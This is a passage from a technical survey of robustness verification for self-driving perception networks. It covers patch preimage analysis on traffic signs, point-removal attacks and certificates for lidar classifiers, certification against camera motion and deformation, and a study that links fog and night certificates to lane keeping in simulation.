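Björklund and colleagues then compared the two programs on colour images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), scaled to 32 by 32 pixels. They placed rectangular patches, from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, at random positions and allowed ten minutes for each case. One network had three fully connected layers of 300 neurons, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The other was a small convolutional network. The table gives the results for under-approximations. A case is "hard"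 if at least one of the programs tested had to split.

| Network and cases | Average ratio, PREMAP | Average ratio, PREMAP2 | Reached 0.9, PREMAP | Reached 0.9, PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, all | 0.54 | 0.88 | 50% | 85% |
| Fully connected, hard | 0.37 | 0.84 | 32% | 79% |
| Convolutional, all | 0.37 | 0.71 | 36% | 70% |
| Convolutional, hard | 0.31 | 0.69 | 30% | 68% |

PREMAP2 completed almost twice as many cases as the original PREMAP, and more than twice as many of the hard ones. It was also faster, averaging 204 seconds on the convolutional network compared with 392 for PREMAP. The convolutional network has fewer parameters than the fully connected one but is harder to analyse, because its first layer alone produces 28,800 values that pass through a ReLU.

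A completion rate of 70% means that the program proved enough within the time limit for 70% of patches, not that 70% of patches are safe. In the other 30% of cases, it ran out of time, and most of the patterns may still have been safe. The averages imply that it had usually proved less than a third of the safe set in those cases. Patches near the centre of the image, where the sign is, took longer than patches near the edge.

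The over-approximations look better, with 94% completed on both networks, but many were trivial. Most patterns leave the label unchanged, so the full set is often already within 10% of the preimage before the program does any work.

Each result also applies to only one position of the patch. A 4 by 4 patch can occupy 841 positions in a 32 by 32 image. At 204 seconds per position, covering all of them for one image would take about two days on the graphics card Björklund and colleagues used.

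Larger networks will probably remain difficult. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that computing provable preimage bounds is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Their method, developed at the University of Verona, gives high statistical confidence instead of proof.

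### Why volume is not frequency on the road

Björklund and colleagues also moved a 4 by 4 patch across an image of a speed limit sign and estimated the safe share at each position. The share fell slightly near the "5", which distinguishes the sign from other speed limits. The result depends heavily on which patterns the program counts.

A 4 by 4 colour patch has 16 pixels with three values each, or 48 free values. Measuring volume amounts to choosing each value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Nearly all such patches look like multicoloured static, whereas a real sticker usually has large areas of a single colour.

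Suppose we call a patch plain if its 16 red values differ from one another by at most 10% of the full range, and the same is true of its green and blue values. The probability that a random pattern is plain is about 3 × 10⁻⁴². If 99.9% of patterns are safe, the unsafe 0.1% has more than 10³⁸ times the volume of all the plain patches combined. Every plain patch, in every colour, could therefore cause a misreading without changing the 99.9% figure, and random sampling would almost certainly never produce a plain patch.

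The percentage is not evidence that plain stickers are harmless, though they may well be. The polytopes are more useful for judging a particular sticker, because anyone can check whether it satisfies their inequalities. A developer could also define a smaller perturbation set in which all 16 pixels have the same colour, leaving only three free values.

The 0.9 threshold has a similar weakness. In 48 dimensions, trimming about 0.1% from each end of every value's range removes 10% of the volume. A proved region could therefore reach the threshold while leaving out every patch in which any value is at its minimum or maximum, including a pure white sticker.

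Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a review from the University of Warwick, gives a more general definition that makes the choice of patterns explicit. The probabilistic robustness of a network at an image x is

PR(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x)

where x′ is a changed image drawn from a stated distribution around x. The volume share corresponds to a uniform distribution. Zhao argues that such measures are more practical than worst-case ones in ordinary conditions, where a sufficiently low failure rate may be acceptable, and that worst-case measures suit security. Someone trying to fool a car will look for a pattern that works, so it offers little protection that 99.9% of patterns don't. For accidental damage, a probability is the right kind of measure, but the distribution has to resemble what happens to signs on real roads.

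PREMAP2 partly addresses this by letting the user supply a prior, which weights each pattern by how likely or important it is. The program then uses weighted averages instead of simple counts. In a test on a dark photograph of a sign, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than any in the original, since a sticker photographed in the same light would probably be dark too. They still allowed bright patches, because an attacker might use lights or reflectors. They chose these weights by reasoning alone, without the data on damaged signs that a realistic prior would need.

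Weighting also makes the samples less informative. If pattern i has weight wᵢ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, n, if all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 if a single pattern has almost all the weight. Björklund and colleagues suggest treating anything below 0.01n as a warning that the volume estimates may be unreliable. In the dark-sign test, it was at least 0.3n, so 2,000 samples were equivalent to at least 600 equally weighted ones.

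More specific priors could reduce the effective sample size much further. If each of the 48 values is weighted separately, and each weighting reduces the effective sample size by 10%, it falls from 2,000 to about 13, or 0.6%. A prior that allowed only plain stickers would almost certainly give every sample a weight of zero, so the program would have to draw its patterns from the prior instead of reweighting uniformly drawn ones.

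## How lidar classifiers fail when points are missing

The perturbation sets described so far change pixel values but keep the number and positions of the pixels the same. A lidar point cloud has no fixed grid. The number of points on a pedestrian depends on the person's distance, and some points disappear when a parked car blocks part of the view or a laser pulse doesn't return. It therefore matters how many points can be missing before a lidar network's label changes.

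In their 2019 study of lidar classifiers, Wicker and Kwiatkowska measured changes to a point cloud by counting missing points, rather than using an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball. Every cloud in such a ball has the same number of points, so the ball cannot represent missing points. They gave two other reasons to avoid these balls. If a network reads the points directly, the ball lets every point move slightly in a different direction, which can destroy the shape that makes an object recognisable. If a network instead divides space into cells and reads the probability that each one is occupied, the ball gives every empty cell a small chance of containing something, which is unrealistic.

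### How PointNet and VoxNet process a point cloud

Their study covered two networks that represent the main ways of handling lidar data. Charles Qi and colleagues introduced the first, PointNet, in 2017. A point cloud has no order, but a computer has to store it as a list, and PointNet gives the same answer whatever order the list is in. It applies the same small network to each point separately, turning the point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, called features. It then takes the highest value of each feature across all the points, a step called max pooling. This leaves 1,024 numbers for the whole object, which fully connected layers use to choose a label.

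Suppose an object has three points and the network computes two features for each. Point A has the values (5, 1), B has (2, 4) and C has (3, 3). Max pooling gives (5, 4), with the 5 coming from A and the 4 from B. Removing C doesn't change this result, but removing A changes it to (3, 4), with the 3 coming from C.

VoxNet, from 2015, divides the space around an object into a cube of small cells, or voxels. Each cell holds the probability that something occupies it, so when points go missing, occupied cells look empty. Three-dimensional convolutions combine neighbouring cells, as an image network combines neighbouring pixels, and fully connected layers then assign the label.

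### The smallest removal that changes the label

Let x be the original cloud, x′ the points that remain after a removal, and N the network. Wicker and Kwiatkowska looked for the removal that solves

minimise |x| − |x′| over all x′ ⊆ x with N(x′) ≠ N(x)

where |x| is the number of points in x. If the smallest such removal consists of k points, the label is certain to survive the loss of any smaller number. The value of k is therefore the lidar counterpart of the maximum safe radius that the same group estimated for road signs.

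A cloud of 2,048 points has 2²⁰⁴⁸ subsets, far too many to try. To narrow the search, they used an idea from PointNet's developers. Let L(x) be the list of features after pooling. The critical point set is

C(x) = { p in x : L(x without p) ≠ L(x) }

In the example above, A and B are critical and C is not. Unless points tie, each of PointNet's 1,024 features takes its value from one point, so at most 1,024 points can be critical. Some points supply several features, so ModelNet objects with 2,048 points usually had only 450 to 500 critical points.

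PointNet's developers presented the critical set as a source of robustness, which is partly true. Unless there are ties, removing any number of non-critical points leaves the pooled features exactly the same, so the label cannot change. But the critical set also shows which points to remove to do the most damage, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska used it for that purpose.

VoxNet has no clear division between critical and non-critical input, since every part of the input has some influence on the features. The researchers therefore treated the most influential 25% as critical.

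### Iterative Salience Occlusion

Their search algorithm, Iterative Salience Occlusion, works as follows:

1. Find the critical points of the current cloud and rank them by saliency, a measure of how strongly each one affects the features.
2. Go down the ranking and remove each point, unless removing it would raise the network's confidence in the original label. Stop as soon as the label changes.
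3. If the label hasn't changed by the end of the ranking, find the critical points of the smaller cloud and continue. This catches points such as C, which became critical only after A had gone.
4. Once the label has changed, try putting each removed point back, and leave it in if the label is still wrong.
5. Start again from the full cloud with a different ranking, which may lead to a smaller removal, until a condition set by the user is met.

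In one example, PointNet labelled a man in a winter coat and hat as a plant after the algorithm had removed 32 of his 2,048 points. In another, the network recognised a car with 94% confidence, but labelled it a sofa after the algorithm had removed 26 points. When the researchers removed points from the same car at random, the label changed only after 1,905 had gone.

The algorithm can also attack PointNet without access to its weights. It finds the critical points by removing one point at a time and checking whether the network's output changes. On objects from driving data, this method produced the same results but took an average of 24 seconds per object instead of five.

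Wicker and Kwiatkowska proved that the algorithm finds the smallest possible removal if it tries every ranking of the critical points. This is impossible in practice, since 450 points have more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders. Their proof also seems to leave out the confidence rule in step 2. If removing either of two points alone would raise the network's confidence, but removing both would change the label, the algorithm may skip both under every ranking.

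The algorithm had two seconds per object on one dataset and five on another, so its search was far from exhaustive. The results show that the networks are vulnerable but do not certify anything. Any removal the algorithm found causes a real failure, and the number of points removed is an upper limit on k. When it found none, a small removal that causes a failure may still exist.

### Results on driving data

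The researchers trained both networks on three datasets. ModelNet10 and ModelNet40 contain computer-designed objects in 10 and 40 categories. The two-second cutoff applied to ModelNet10 and the five-second cutoff to ModelNet40. The third dataset contains 5,000 real objects from KITTI, a collection of sensor recordings from a car driving in a city. The networks had to label these objects as "car", "truck" or "other". For each trained network, the researchers ran the search on 200 test objects and compared it with random removal. The table shows how many objects still had the correct label after each method removed up to a given share of the points.

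| Network and data | Method | None removed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxNet, KITTI | Random | 71.5% | 55.5% | 30.0% | 13.5% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | Search | 71.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PointNet, KITTI | Random | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| PointNet, KITTI | Search | 73.0% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | Random | 76.1% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 12.3% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | Search | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
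| PointNet, ModelNet40 | Random | 82.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.3% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | Search | 82.5% | 17.9% | 4.1% | 0% |

Randomly removing half the points on a vehicle hardly affects PointNet's accuracy, but removing a quarter of the points using the search lowers it from 73.0% to 49.5% on KITTI. A developer who tested only with random removal would miss this weakness. VoxNet gets every object wrong when the search removes a quarter of the points. On ModelNet40, removing 6.5% of the input was enough to bring VoxNet's accuracy to zero.

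A longer search might have fooled the network on more objects, so the 49.5% is not a guaranteed minimum. PointNet was more robust on KITTI than on ModelNet40, possibly because it had only three categories to confuse on KITTI.

The critical points explain much of the gap between random removal and the search. When 450 to 500 of 2,048 points are critical, removing 25% of the cloud at random deletes about 120 of them, scattered across the object. When one is removed, the next-highest value often comes from a nearby point, so the features probably change very little. The search removes the points whose loss does the most harm, then finds and removes their replacements.

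Dependence on a few points can also cause errors when points are wrong rather than missing. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) describes *Refocusing*, a method based on the finding that the most influential points under pooling are often corrupted outliers. Reducing their influence can make a network more robust.

### From cropped objects to road scenes

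These classifiers had an easier task than a vehicle's perception system. Wicker and Kwiatkowska cut each KITTI object out of its scene using a manually drawn box, so the networks never had to find an object among buildings and trees. The tests also included only objects with enough points to be easily recognisable. This excluded distant pedestrians and cars with few points, whose classification may be the most sensitive to missing points.

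The removals also need not resemble anything that happens on a road. A lamp post hides a continuous strip of a car, whereas the search might delete 26 scattered points and leave their neighbours in place. This weakens the counterexamples as evidence about ordinary driving. A proof that no removal of up to 100 points changes a label would not have this weakness, because it would cover every possible subset of that size, including any points hidden by a lamp post or bush.

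Attackers can also remove points deliberately. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) describe experiments that used lasers to interfere with a lidar. Some attacks added false points in the shape of an object, while others suppressed nearly all the points in a sector of the view. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that researchers consider hiding a real object more dangerous than adding a false one, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

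If an attack removes every lidar point on a car, no classifier can recognise the car from that sweep, regardless of which points were critical. The autonomous vehicle then has to use earlier sweeps, detect that data is missing, or rely on another sensor.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues simulated both types of attack on Waymo's recordings of real traffic and tested nine modern object detectors on the full scenes. Detectors that scored better on normal data tended to cope better with missing points, but they were also more likely to report vehicles that didn't exist. The researchers traced these false detections to the common practice of pasting stored objects into new scenes to create more training examples. Making a detector better at recognising cars from partial evidence can apparently also make it easier to deceive.

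### Proofs for point clouds

Wicker and Kwiatkowska suggested that their saliency measures could help the group's image verification methods derive safety bounds for 3D networks. The later certificates for point clouds came from other institutions, and most of them deal with moved points rather than missing ones.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presented 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud models, developed mainly at ETH Zurich. It applies bound propagation to PointNet. For a rotation, it starts by bounding each coordinate of each point between two linear functions of the angle.

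Max pooling is the hardest step, because PointNet takes the maximum over every point in the cloud, while image networks usually pool only a few values at a time. Earlier verifiers used a constant as the upper limit, which loses the connection with the inputs. For example, if a lies between −1 and 0.25 and b lies between 0 and 1, the old limit is max(a, b) ≤ 1. Lorenz and colleagues derived limits such as

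max(a, b) ≤ 0.25 + 0.75b

which is much lower when b is small. Their verifier does this for groups of up to ten values, then combines the results in the same way.

They certified PointNet against rotations of up to 60° either way about the upright axis for 95.7% of the objects it labelled correctly, in a sample of 100 from ModelNet40. They split the range into 2° steps and used clouds of only 64 points. When they allowed 3° either way without splitting, the certified share fell from 93.5% for clouds of 64 points to 37.1% for clouds of 1,024.

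Training a network for certification made a big difference. One network trained this way, for clouds of 2,048 points, was 77.4% accurate, and the verifier certified 94.9% of its correct labels when each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, or roughly 1% of the object's size. These experiments left out the alignment networks that improve PointNet's accuracy. *3DVerifier* (Mu and Ruan, 2022) extended the approach to include them.

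Randomised smoothing scales better to large point clouds. It runs a network on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that the label stays the same for every input within a certain range of the original. The method estimates the margin by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times per object, and not to the original network.

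With this approach, *TPC* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of 83.8% for rotations of up to 60° either way, compared with 81.0% for a version of 3DCertify. For rotations of up to 180°, which include every direction a car could face, the figure is still 81.3%. *3DeformRS* (2022) also uses smoothing, to certify against a range of spatial deformations. Its certificates are comparable to or better than those of Lorenz and colleagues, and it scales well with the number of points.

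These figures are high, but the methods rotate a fixed set of points. When a real car turns, the lidar stops detecting some surfaces and starts detecting others, so points disappear and new ones appear, and a certificate for rotation does not cover these changes.

### Guarantees against missing points

Two methods do cover deletion, and both rely on voting. *PointGuard* (2021) classifies many random samples of the points and returns the majority label, with a guarantee that is again probabilistic. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the randomness. It assigns each point to one of 400 smaller clouds using a hash function, which turns the point's coordinates into a number that looks random but is always the same for that point. A network then labels each small cloud, and the method returns the most common label.

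Deleting a point affects only the small cloud that contained it. At worst, this takes one vote from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up. Apart from a possible adjustment of one vote for ties, the label therefore survives the deletion of any

t = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

points, where the brackets mean rounding down. If 300 small clouds vote for "car" and 59 for "truck", t is 120. After 120 deletions, "car" would still win by at least 180 votes to 179.

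The method achieved a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40 when an attacker could add, delete or alter any 50 of an object's 10,000 points. At similar accuracy on unattacked objects, PointGuard and ordinary smoothing both had a certified accuracy of zero.

This guarantee covers only small losses of points. Even if all 400 small clouds agree, t cannot exceed 200, or 2% of the points. That is slightly more than the 1.6% whose removal made the classifier label the man in the winter coat as a plant, but far less than a parked car can hide. Using more small clouds would raise the limit, but each would contain fewer than the current 25 or so points and be harder to classify. Classifying one object also takes up to half a second, which is slow for a vehicle that must classify many objects several times a second.

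*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents a more recent method, which returns to moved points and has a less convincing guarantee. The method divides a cloud into 32 overlapping groups according to each point's role in the overall shape, then takes a vote. The paper reports certificates for total movements of up to about 0.12. In a cloud of 1,024 points scaled to a radius of 1, each point can then move by about 0.004 if the movement is spread evenly, which is less than a centimetre on a car.

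The theorem limits how many points can switch groups, but not how the network responds when points move within a group. A very sensitive network could change its vote even if no point switched groups, so the theorem does not seem to guarantee the label unless the network satisfies some further condition.

### Lidar detectors

All these certificates apply to single objects already separated from their surroundings. For full detectors, recent studies mostly measure robustness rather than prove it. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) points out that a successful attack is hard to interpret, because the detector may be weak or the attack unusually strong. It therefore tests six lidar detectors against increasingly severe perturbations. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a gain on corrupted data of about four percentage points in average precision, a standard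 score for detectors. Its method, which includes simulating extreme weather, gives no guarantee for any particular scene.

General verification tools are starting to support three-dimensional convolution and pooling, which VoxNet uses. *NNV3* (2026) describes one such tool. This support makes proofs about such networks more practical, although a detector for a full road scene is much larger than VoxNet.

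In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a form of smoothing to certify some properties of the lidar detector SECOND. They used 62 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, each with another car directly ahead. When that car could turn by up to 20° either way, they certified in every scene that the predicted box would overlap the true one by at least 50% (the volume the boxes share divided by the total volume they cover). When it could turn by 25°, they could not certify this in any scene.

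They also tried to certify that the detector's confidence would stay above 0.8, a common threshold for reporting a vehicle, but failed in every scene, even for turns of at most 10°. In tests, the smoothed detector's confidence did fall below 0.8 at some angle in every scene, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. The original detector's confidence also fell below 0.8 in about 80% of the scenes. A planner that ignored boxes below the threshold could therefore miss a car that the detector had located correctly.

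Changes in distance were harder still, and the researchers could not certify either property in any scene when the car ahead could be anywhere between 10 and 11 metres away. Even the successful certificates hold with only 95% confidence, and they depend on an assumption about how the sensor data changes between sampled positions, which the researchers checked only by experiment.

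## Describing fog, darkness and camera movement as sets of images

Most of the camera certificates described earlier cover a pixel ball, in which every pixel value can change independently by a small amount. Nightfall and fog change an image much more. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a white lane marking falls from 0.9 by day to 0.2 at night, an ℓ∞ ball around the daytime image needs a radius of at least 0.7 to contain the night image.

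No useful classifier could be robust over a ball that wide. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around any image already contains a plain grey picture in which every value is 0.5. The network gives that picture a single label, so even with better training or a better verifier, it can't be robust at this radius on both a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) raise a related objection in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They argue that a ball containing a night image must also contain images that no camera could produce, so a bound over the ball gives no information about real disturbances. This conclusion goes a little too far, because a property proved for the whole ball would also hold for every real image inside it. The impossible images are still a problem, because they often prevent such a proof from succeeding.

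Small balls also remain useful for slight changes with no particular pattern, such as sensor noise. They suit deliberate attacks too, because an attacker's changes don't have to resemble the effects of weather.

For larger changes, researchers describe the perturbation set with a few physical quantities. Let κ stand for these quantities, such as the angle of the camera or the strength of the fog, and let G(κ) be the image that they produce. The perturbation set is then

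{ G(κ) : κ in B }

where B is the range of conditions to cover. With only one quantity, the set is a curve through a space of thousands of dimensions, and the verifier has one unknown number to deal with instead of thousands. The resulting certificate is only as realistic as the function G.

### Proofs about a moving camera

Camera movement is a good candidate for this approach because geometry determines much of its effect. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, studied flat surfaces such as traffic signs and road markings. They work at Joby Aviation, an aircraft company, and Safe Intelligence, a verification company. A homography is the mapping between two camera views of the same flat surface. For a camera that moves between the views, it is the matrix

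H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

Here K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, and t is its displacement. The vector n gives the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance. A pixel at (u, v) moves to the position found by multiplying (u, v, 1) by H and dividing the first two components of the result by the third. This division produces perspective, which makes the far edge of a turned sign look shorter than the near edge.

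Earlier verifiers handled only changes without perspective, which researchers still study. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, that handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation faster and more precisely.

A small camera movement can change pixel values drastically. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by 1° shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. A pixel near the edge of a sign may go from black to white and then to grey as the angle increases. Plotted against the angle, the pixel's value forms a curve, which Durand and colleagues enclose between straight lines, much as a verifier encloses a ReLU.

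The program first samples the pixel's value at several angles and fits lines to the samples. These lines might be wrong between samples, so the program also uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the value can change. Suppose the samples are 0.1° apart and the value changes by at most 0.5 per degree. Between two samples, the value can't rise above their average by more than 0.025. From limits like this, the program calculates how far the curve might cross each line, then shifts the line by that amount. The shifted lines are sound bounds for every angle in the range. Because the bounds for all pixels are formulas in the same angle, the verifier also keeps track of how the pixels change together.

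The researchers tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images per dataset. For German traffic signs, they certified no cases under any of six camera movements, which were rotations of up to 5° or displacements of up to 1 metre. The verifier ran out of time in 178 cases, so whether the network fails in those is unknown. These networks had also done badly on ordinary pixel balls. Networks that recognise handwritten digits did better, with 76% of images certified when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°.

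They also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. Only 16% of images passed when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and 1% when it could rotate by 1°. Nobody had trained this network to be robust, so the figures may reflect ordinary training more than what is achievable.

The method assumes that the object is flat and that nothing comes between it and the camera as the view changes. If the camera only rotates, the formula is exact for scenes of any shape, because rotation doesn't reveal anything that was hidden behind something else. When a camera moves forward past parked cars, new surfaces come into view that a homography can't represent.

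For such scenes, researchers can use a dense 3D scan to work out what the camera would see from each position. The 2026 verification competition included a problem set of this kind, based on scans of indoor rooms. According to Ladner and colleagues, typical movements were 0.00001 metres and 0.00025°. The verifier receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so the camera movement becomes a kind of pixel ball again. This is probably why the movements are so small.

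Another option is to write the transformation as extra network layers in front of the perception network, so that an ordinary verifier can analyse both together. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that the resulting bounds are often too loose to be informative. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also models camera geometry, but uses it to compute a certified estimate of the camera's position and orientation from an image.

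The function G can also be a trained network. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generative network produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the two distances agree. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated range, but not real photographs that differ from them.

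### Smoothing over deformations

Randomised smoothing, used for lidar in the previous section, avoids bounding individual pixels. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to images that rotate, stretch or shift. Adel Bibi, Naeemullah Khan and Philip Torr were at Oxford, and their co-authors were at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia.

To certify rotations, their method turns an image by many random angles between −λ and λ, runs the network on each copy and averages the scores. Let p_A be the average score for the leading label and p_B the average for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier keeps its label for any rotation θ with

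|θ| < λ (p_A − p_B)

This follows from how much the ranges of angles overlap. Suppose λ is 30°, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, so the certificate extends to 24°. The original angles lie between −30° and 30°, and a rotation of 24° shifts them to between −6° and 54°. The two ranges share 60% of their angles. At worst, the leading label loses 0.4 on the other 40%, and the runner-up gains 0.4. Both then have 0.5, so any smaller rotation leaves the original label ahead.

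The argument doesn't depend on the network's layers or weights, so smoothing works for large networks. Alfarra and colleagues certified 39% of a sample of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 10° either way, and 91.8% of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. They had trained the networks on images deformed in the same way. For shifts of up to five pixels on ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 48.2%, below the 63.3% they list for the method later published as *TSS* (2020). They attribute the lower figure to poor training of their network.

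On CIFAR-10, they also certified 50.4% of images against any combination of rotations of up to 10°, size changes of up to 20% and shifts of up to five pixels.

The same paper shows why it helps to use few parameters. In its most general version, every pixel can move in its own direction, and the certificate holds up to a limit on the total movement. For 60% of CIFAR-10 images, this limit was at least 2 pixels. But moving all 1,024 pixels by 2 pixels each gives a total of √(1,024 × 2²), or 64. Such a certificate therefore covers almost nothing that a person would notice, whereas a shift of the whole image is easy to cover when it is described with two numbers.

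A deterministic certificate, such as those of Durand and colleagues, applies to the original network and holds with certainty. A smoothing certificate, as with lidar, applies only to the averaged classifier and has a small chance of being wrong. Alfarra and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which left a 0.1% chance that the estimate was too high. A car that certified ten frames a second this way would have to run its network a million times a second. In practice, a developer would compute the certificates in advance for recorded images.

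The pixels of a rotated image rarely line up with the original grid, so software interpolates each value from its neighbours. As a result, rotating an image twice by 5° gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 10°. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this prevents a direct certificate for an image that has already been rotated. They therefore bound the interpolation error, either statistically or by working backwards from the rotated image.

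Alfarra and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their classifier in terms of the original image and the total angle, so interpolation happens only once. But a car with a tilted camera receives only the tilted image. To use the smoothed classifier, it would have to rotate that image again, and the theorem doesn't seem to cover this exactly.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, applied smoothing to camera movements. Using 3D scans of indoor rooms, they achieved a certified accuracy of 81.7% when the camera could move up to 10 centimetres forwards or backwards. This is 10,000 times as far as in the competition problems, which come from the same dataset. Their follow-up, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), reached about 80% with only 30% of the projected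 images.

The comparison shows how much smoothing can extend the certified range by accepting a small chance of error. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that such probabilistic guarantees aren't enough for safety-critical uses because some certificates will be false, and it proposes a deterministic alternative.

Smoothing can also use variations learned from images. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tested this on a network that labels each pixel in photographs of faces. At one noise level, the method certified 84.3% of pixels correctly, compared with 26.9% with ordinary pixel noise. Road scenes vary much more than portraits, so it is unclear how well the method would work for driving.

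### Guarantees for video

A vehicle's camera produces a sequence of images, and many of the changes between frames come from movement. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extended Oxford's game-based search to such sequences. The Mobile Autonomy grant and the European Research Council funded the work, which appeared at a conference in 2020.

Their method uses optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each pixel appears to move from one frame to the next. It perturbs the flow and measures distance by the total change to the flow rather than to the frames. As in the group's search on road signs, two players look for the maximum safe radius, which here is the smallest change to the flow that alters the video's label.

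Wu and Kwiatkowska tested a network that recognises sports in short clips. A barely visible change to the optical flow made the network label a long jump as floor gymnastics with 86% confidence. For a clip of a hammer throw, the search found a misclassified video at a distance of 5,670.31, while the proven lower limit on the safe radius was 52.95. The true radius could be anywhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of 107.

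As with road signs, the lower limit holds only if the search grid is fine enough for the network's Lipschitz constant. The theorem measures grid spacing as a distance between optical flows, but the Lipschitz constant applies to distances between videos. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that the relation between the two distances depends on how the software extracts the flow, but they don't explore it. Without knowing that relation, one can't confirm that the grid was fine enough.

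They also considered brightening whole frames, which is closer to what happens on a road. For the hammer throw, they certified increases up to an ℓ2 distance of 548.68, the distance produced by raising every pixel value in two of the colour frames by 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, a viewer wouldn't notice the difference.

The search is slow as well. Computing the information needed for the upper limit takes about 30 minutes per frame, and a single update to the lower limit can take hours. The network also gives one label to an entire clip, whereas a driving system has to respond to each new frame.

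### From a foggy image to a steering error

None of these certificates shows whether a car would stay in its lane. Ghalan and colleagues at Western Michigan University tried to link certificates to lane keeping by bounding the output of end-to-end steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun, then comparing the verification results with drives in the CARLA simulator.

They used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. The simulated car was a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 20 miles per hour, with one front camera. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions alone and another on all four conditions. These networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and they trained them using a larger network as the teacher.

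At regular points along each road, which they call poses, the simulator produced a clear image and an image of the same view in, say, fog. The perturbation set consists of every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The fog strength s ranges from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (full fog), and at s = 0.5 each pixel is halfway between its clear and fully fogged values. Bound propagation gives limits on the steering command that hold for all values of s. To keep these limits tight, the researchers divided the range of s into 16 parts and bounded the steering command separately for each.

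The researchers had first tried a standard formula for fog, in which light from an object fades with distance and a uniform glow replaces it. It reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 on the road area (1 would be a perfect match). But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Evidently, an image can look right and still be a poor substitute for predicting how a network will steer. Formulas for night failed in the same way.

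Real photographs were also unsuitable, because the clear and foggy pictures in the available dataset came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, so two fixed images can't represent it.

Next, they needed to know how much steering error the car could tolerate. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres on each side. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δδ, the car's heading drifts steadily and its sideways error grows with the square of time. After T seconds, the car is off course by

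y = v² T² Δδ / (2L)

where v is its speed, 8.94 metres per second, and L is the distance between its axles, 3.005 metres. The researchers took T to be 1.85 seconds, which they call the reaction horizon. It represents how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Setting y to 0.668 gives

Δδ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians

or about 0.84°. The network expresses steering as a fraction of its 70° limit, which is 1.222 radians, so the tolerance is 0.0147 / 1.222 = 0.0120.

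The researchers compared this tolerance with the average change in steering over all the poses on the road, so changes to the left and right cancelled out. They had first used the change for the worst single image, but that test rejected networks that drove well. They certified a network for a condition if the average stayed within the tolerance even when each pose could have a different value of s.

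Each network also drove three simulated laps under each condition at full strength. The table leaves out clear conditions, where all four networks stayed in their lane and the certificate is meaningless because there is no disturbance to bound.

| Road and network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear images | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
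| Highway, trained on all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear images | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
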